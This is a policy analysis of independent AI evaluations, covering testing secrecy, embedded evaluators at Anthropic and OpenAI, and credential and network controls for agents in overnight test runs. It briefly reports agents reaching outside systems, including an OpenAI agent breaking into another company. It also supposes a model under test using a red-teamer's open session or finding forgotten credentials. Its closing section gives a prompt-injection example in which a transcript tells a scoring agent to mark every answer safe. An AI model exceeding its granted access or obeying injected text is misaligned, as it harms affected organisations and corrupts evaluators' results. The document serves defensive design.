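Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that independent evaluations are meant to give people a reason to believe a developer's safety claims, and that an evaluation gives them little reason if they can't examine its criteria and evaluators. Critics may suspect favouritism if the government approves a model, or a grudge if it objects to one. The article accepts that some test details should stay classified and calls for narrow restrictions to protect them.

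The best argument for secrecy is that the government may learn from the tests what new models can do before its adversaries know. In Semafor's *View*, a commentator argues that this head start could help with cyberattack and defence, and that a government would want to keep it private anyway. He also doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe, so publishing the framework might give the public too much confidence in the tests.

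This is a strong reason to hide the test questions, the results and the exact threshold for a covered model, but a weak reason to hide the rules for accounts. SP 800-53 is public, and agencies still use it to protect sensitive systems. The government could publish the minimum login strength, the rule for ending access and the criteria for partners without revealing any test questions.

Withholding some partners' names may be easier to justify, since attackers could use a list of everyone with early access to choose targets. METR, an evaluator, reported that during 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys for public models and later searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An outside assessor would still need to check a confidential list.

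### Which government tests first

In September 2026 the United States reportedly asked that its agencies test new models before the UK's AI Security Institute does. The head start that Semafor's commentator describes would be one reason to want this, because a foreign government that tests a model first learns about it before the United States does.

The order of testing affects how much time each tester gets. Suppose A finishes a model 40 days before its launch. If US agencies use 30 of those days and the institute can start only afterwards, the institute has ten days, six to eight of them working days, which is too short even for AL1.

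The two governments can test at the same time, because A can give each its own accounts on separate copies of the model, with neither able to see the other's questions or results. If the US government insists on going first, A should start testing earlier or delay the launch so that the British testers don't lose testing time.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for weeks or months, with access to some of the systems its employees use. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting such evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman, who spoke of "employee-like access", promised to match that commitment. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

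Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. On 16 November, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, with Apollo's terms at OpenAI.

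| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space, and internal systems roughly equivalent to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, related data, monitoring systems and records of flagged behaviour |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
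| Publication | Anthropic has no veto over findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question publicly | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo has more time than outsiders usually get. Earlier in 2026, researchers from METR and another non-profit investigated the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the researchers had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a person's.

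Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators fall into three tiers, and METR has the third and most generous. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. These tiers are different from AL1 to AL3. AL3 requires full access to a model's internal calculations, which would reveal much of the architecture that Anthropic withholds from METR.

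### Accounts and monitoring on someone else's laptop

Company hardware solves several of the problems P has with V-417. Anthropic can give each METR evaluator a unique account, tie it to one laptop, and close the account on the evaluator's last day. It can also block access to customer data with the same rules it applies to employees.

The disadvantage is that a company can usually see what happens on its own computers. If Anthropic monitors METR's six evaluators the way it monitors its staff, it could read their test plans and draft findings weeks before publication.

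OpenAI's published protocols include a secure on-site environment, which raises the same difficulty. The evaluators could work with confidential material on the developer's computers and write their conclusions on their own machines, with a check that no restricted files move between the two. The developer's security staff would receive alerts about attempts to copy weights or open forbidden data, but should not pass the evaluators' questions to the team that built the model.

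### How independent they are

Anthropic has said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Both companies still choose their evaluators, so an organisation that publishes harsh findings might worry that it will not be invited back. Shortly before Anthropic announced its terms, Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over publication. METR's right to challenge redactions suggests that Anthropic made concessions.

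OpenAI also lets Apollo's evaluators talk freely only to employees it has approved in advance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors also cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

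The rule could deter the people whose concerns are most important to hear. For example, an engineer outside the approved list who thinks a training method is making a model deceptive can't explain this to Apollo without her employer finding out that she made contact. OpenAI's programme needs whistleblower protection like that in the US insider-threat order, such as an independent person who can receive the engineer's concern and pass it on without her name.

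Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless it establishes the point independently or OpenAI provides an "attestation", here a formal company statement rather than a hardware check in a secure enclave. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms, welcomes the programme and concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

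That judgement seems right. OpenAI is giving the assessors a good deal of access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says they may receive resources including source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the evaluation. But employees don't normally need permission to speak to a colleague. Mother Jones goes further and argues that an independent investigation would not give OpenAI so much say over what the assessors examine. Mother Jones's parent company is suing OpenAI, so its tone should be treated with some caution, but the restrictions it describes come largely from the assessors' own announcements.

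OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement.

Apollo may already have used that right. On 5 December, Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Apollo's head of research had accused OpenAI of reducing the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The report comes from a small outlet and relies on a social media post, so it is too early to say who is right.

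A and E could prevent many disputes of this kind by listing the models, training stages, permitted actions and dates in the project record before the evaluators arrive. If A later removed a training stage from the list, E could publish the change.

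## AI agents as account holders, 2025 to 2026

A project record can list everyone who may work on A's model, but much of a test runs unattended. The red-teamer starts a run in the evening and reads the results the next morning. Overnight, test software sends the prompts, the model under test chooses which tools to use, and a helper agent scores the answers. Each of these may need a credential, such as an API key or the password to a practice computer, so P has to decide whose identity each one uses.

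### When an agent borrows a login

The quickest option is to run everything as V-417. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by two of the institute's identity specialists, says that people now commonly share their credentials with agents, and compares this to the old habit of sharing passwords.

Suppose account V-417 downloads 200 transcripts at 02:10. P's log can't show whether the red-teamer did this herself, her test software did it on schedule, or the model under test found her open session and used it. P had the same problem with the shared account V-TEAM, but here one of the account's users may be the model under test.

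The agent also gets all her permissions. These may include reading E's draft findings, although the test only requires sending prompts to one model. If something goes wrong, P can stop the agent only by closing her account, which also stops her from investigating.

An AI agent that borrows a person's login also makes that login less secure. The agent can't touch a physical security key, so it can act as that person only by reusing a session they have already opened. Anyone else who copies the session can then use the account without the key.

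P should instead give each run its own identity and record that V-417 is responsible for it. Kotz, summarising comments that two industry coalitions sent to NIST, calls for records that clearly separate what a person intended from what an agent did. P could then log separately that the red-teamer asked for 500 test questions and that the software also downloaded 200 transcripts.

### Giving a program its own identity

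IA-9, the SP 800-53 control on service identification, requires an organisation to uniquely identify and authenticate the services and applications it selects before they communicate with users, devices or other services. None of NIST's three baselines includes IA-9, so P would have to add it and decide which programs it covers. P should include the test software, the helper agents and the gateway to each model. Otherwise, a gateway might accept prompts from any program on P's network.

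P could meet IA-9 with workload identity, which gives a running program a unique identity that other systems can verify. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) suggests SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to programs, as one way to do this for agents. SPIRE is software that implements SPIFFE.

Before the overnight run, P registers the approved version of the test software. When the program starts, P's identity service checks which machine it is running on and which software it is. If both match the registration, the service issues a signed certificate in the name "run-0612/test-software", valid for an hour. The program holds a matching private key, which it uses to prove the certificate is its own. The red-teamer doesn't have to put a password in her script, so the script can't leak one.

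The same software might test A's model and B's model on the same night, and without the run number both runs would share an identity.

Workload identity establishes which program is running, but not what a model inside that program will do. The same approved software might send a harmless question and then try to delete a database. The platform therefore also has to limit what the program can do with its identity.

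### One token from issue to expiry

P can set these limits with a delegation token, which names both the program using it and the person responsible. OAuth 2.0, a common standard for letting one program act for a user without the user's password, has an extension for this. The token for the overnight run might contain:

```
responsible person   V-417
program              run-0612/test-software
project              31
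valid at             the gateway to A's model
allows               send prompts
expires              22:15
```

The token should allow only what the person, the program and the task all permit. In set notation, where ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∩ means "what the sets have in common":

permissions(token) ⊆ permissions(person) ∩ permissions(program) ∩ permissions(task)

The red-teamer may send prompts and download transcripts, and the test software may send prompts and save answers. This task requires only sending prompts to A's model, so the token allows only that. The software would need a separate token to save the answers.

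The token goes through these steps:

1. At 21:58 the red-teamer logs in with her security key and starts the run. P's access rule confirms that her project allows it.
2. At 22:00 the test software proves its identity to P's token service and asks to use A's model. The service checks the rule again and issues the token.
3. The software sends the token with each prompt, along with a new signature made with its private key. The gateway checks the signature, the model, the action and the time.
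4. At 22:12 the software asks for a replacement. P checks again that V employs the red-teamer and that A still consents.
5. At 22:15 the first token expires, and the software continues with the second.
6. At 06:00 the run ends. P cancels the run's identity and issues no more tokens.

If V recorded the red-teamer's dismissal at 22:05, P would refuse the replacement at 22:12, and the run would lose access to the model three minutes later.

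The signature in step 3 protects against a thief who copies the token but not the private key. NIST's specialists recommend Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which adds such a signature and can prevent many kinds of token theft.

The agent that scores the answers should get a separate token that allows it only to read this run's transcripts and save its scores. The token should record that V-417 started the test software and that the software started the scorer. NIST's post mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development, as a way to carry this history from one agent to the next and reduce the permissions at each step.

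An eight-hour run uses about 40 tokens if the token is replaced every 12 minutes. Replacement takes no effort from the red-teamer, but the run now depends on the token service. If the service fails for more than a few minutes, the run stops, so the software should save its progress and be able to resume.

### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a chatbot owned by the sales software company Salesloft. The tokens connected Drift to its customers' Salesforce accounts, so credentials stolen from one service could give access to the accounts of multiple companies.

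According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025. They then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens for its customers' connections. The attackers used the tokens to export data from many companies between 8 August and at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Salesforce accepted the stolen tokens as genuine, so the attackers didn't need to exploit a flaw in it.

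Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations potentially affected by the breach. The Hacker News later reported that 22 companies had confirmed by September that they were affected.

The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Narrow permissions limited the damage, because the tokens worked only for accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift and didn't give access to anyone else's email at the same company.

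Customers did not learn of the token theft right away. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on 20 August and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, but its alert did not say that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company, reports that it learned of the theft on 23 August, six days after the attackers had exported the text of its customer support cases. Cloudflare searched that text, found 104 of its own API tokens, and replaced them all. It found no suspicious activity linked to them.

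P would create a similar danger if its test-management software stored permanent keys for all five developers' models. If the software instead requested a token for each run, an attacker would find only the tokens in use at the time. The token service would then be the more valuable target, so P should keep it on a separate system with very few administrators.

P should also search saved transcripts for credentials, as Cloudflare did with its support cases. An agent may print a key while trying to fix an error, and the key is then saved in a file that many people can read.

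### Fifteen minutes or ninety days

Suppose a thief copies a credential from the red-teamer's run, and it has no signature requirement.

| | 15-minute token | 90-day key |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible use | 15 minutes | 90 days, or 8,640 times as long |
| Average time left if stolen at a random moment | 7.5 minutes | 45 days |
| Thief finds it in a log the next day | Useless | Probably still works |
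| Issued on the first Monday, project ends on the third Friday | Expired long ago | Works for about 71 more days unless P cancels it |

Short-lived tokens are especially useful when an attacker needs time. The attackers who breached Cloudflare's Salesforce account first got in on 12 August, studied the data over several visits, and exported it on 17 August. If their stolen token had expired after 15 minutes, they would have had to steal another for each later visit.

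But the final export took just over three minutes. A 15-minute token stolen at a random moment has about a 78% chance of staying valid long enough for such an export. P should therefore also limit how much data a run can download. If an overnight test normally produces 500 transcripts, P could set a limit of 600, which would stop a thief from taking the whole project's records at once.

Short-lived tokens also fail if a thief can renew them. The Drift attackers also stole refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without the user logging in again. P shouldn't give its test software a refresh token that works without proof of identity. The software in the overnight run has to prove its workload identity at every renewal, so an attacker would need control of the running program, and the renewals would end at 06:00.

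### What NIST has produced so far

NIST has two projects relevant to agents' identities, but neither has produced finished guidance. Their names now use "SI" instead of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, runs the first. In the February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict the agent's actions, and how to link those actions to a person's approval.

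The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November conference talk. NIST plans a project to demonstrate identification, authentication and authorisation for agents. In mid-November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed the status as "Soliciting Comments", though the centre had released a summary of the responses.

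The project will start with agents inside a single enterprise and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. E's agents fall between the two, because they come from another organisation but work under a contract. P may therefore have to adapt the eventual guidance.

NIST's second project will produce overlays that select and adjust SP 800-53 controls for particular uses of AI. One overlay will cover both single agents and groups of agents. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but a January 2026 outline moved the first drafts to the quarter ending in June (NIST, 2026). In early December, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed nothing newer than that outline.

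The agent overlay is the last in NIST's planned series, which NIST expects to finish in 2027 if it has the resources. The January outline covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when a machine will break down. Its draft guidance on least privilege already applies to "users, services, models, and pipelines", which gives some support for limiting a model's permissions as well as a person's.

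The outline is written for a system with a moderate security rating. If P rates the impact of a leak of A's unreleased model as high, it will need stronger controls than those the overlay is based on. Organisations can also choose how many of the overlays' suggestions to use, so P could truthfully say it used an overlay while leaving out most of it.

In May, CISA (2026) announced joint advice on AI agents with the NSA and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Enterprise Security Tech reports that the advice recommends treating every agent as a distinct identity with tightly limited privileges.

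### Extend the old standards or write new ones

NIST's specialists want to build on existing standards, though they accept that these will have to develop further. Shared logins, permanent keys and broad permissions caused trouble long before AI agents, and OAuth and SPIFFE already offer ways to deal with them. *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), from the digital identity software company SpruceID, also describes identity systems that can be adapted for agents.

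Aegis Labs (2026) told NIST that systems designed for people and conventional service accounts do not work well for autonomous agents. It wants a third class of user, with its own method of authorisation. In the comments under NIST's post, one reader points out that an agent can have a known identity and valid permission for every step, yet drift away from the task its user authorised. Another says permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access.

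Some organisations on both sides sell identity products, so the answers they prefer may also benefit their business. A separate NIST request about agent security gives a broader view. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports widespread agreement that basic security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

That seems right for P, because the red-teamer's run uses one model and a short list of actions, which existing standards can describe. The readers' objection is also correct, but a new kind of login wouldn't address it, because no login can establish whether an allowed action serves the test's purpose. New standards would help more where agents from several organisations pass work to one another, or where nobody can list the necessary actions in advance.

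### What a test run should hold

In 2026, agents under test reached outside systems that were not part of their tests. Operators should therefore limit a run's network connections as strictly as its credentials:

| Part of the run | Credentials | Network access |
|---|---|---|
| Test software | Short tokens to send prompts to one model and save this run's answers | The model's gateway, the token service and this run's storage |
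| Model under test | Only fake or practice credentials that work inside the test | The practice computers, with no route to the internet |
| Scoring agent | A token to read this run's transcripts and save scores | This run's storage, and the scoring model if it runs elsewhere |

P should keep the real tokens outside the area where the model's tools run. The test software can attach them to approved requests, so the model never sees them. If a test requires the model to find a password, E should create one that opens only a practice computer.

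When a test needs the internet, P can allow a short list of addresses and send every connection through a gateway that enforces the list. The red-teamer shouldn't be able to add addresses alone, because a mistake could affect organisations that never agreed to take part.

Asking her to approve each action would offer less protection than it seems. If the agent asks 300 times in an evening, she will probably start clicking "allow" without reading, which NIST's specialists call consent fatigue. P should approve routine actions in advance and ask her only about unusual ones, such as a request for a new outside address.

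NIST's specialists warn that even a carefully limited agent may find a software flaw or a forgotten credential that gives it more access. Identity checks can't protect a system that doesn't require them, or one that accepts a password left in an old file. Platform operators therefore have to remove unused credentials, fix known flaws and isolate the test machines. They also need a way to shut down a run that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

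Identity controls also can't stop an agent from misusing access it is meant to have. In a prompt injection, for example, an agent mistakes text in a file or web page for an instruction. Suppose one of the overnight transcripts tells the scorer to mark every answer as safe. If the scorer obeys, it still has a valid identity, reads only the files it is allowed to, and saves the false scores in the correct location. P's log would correctly show which agent wrote them and that V-417 was responsible for the run. E would discover the error only by checking some of the transcripts itself.
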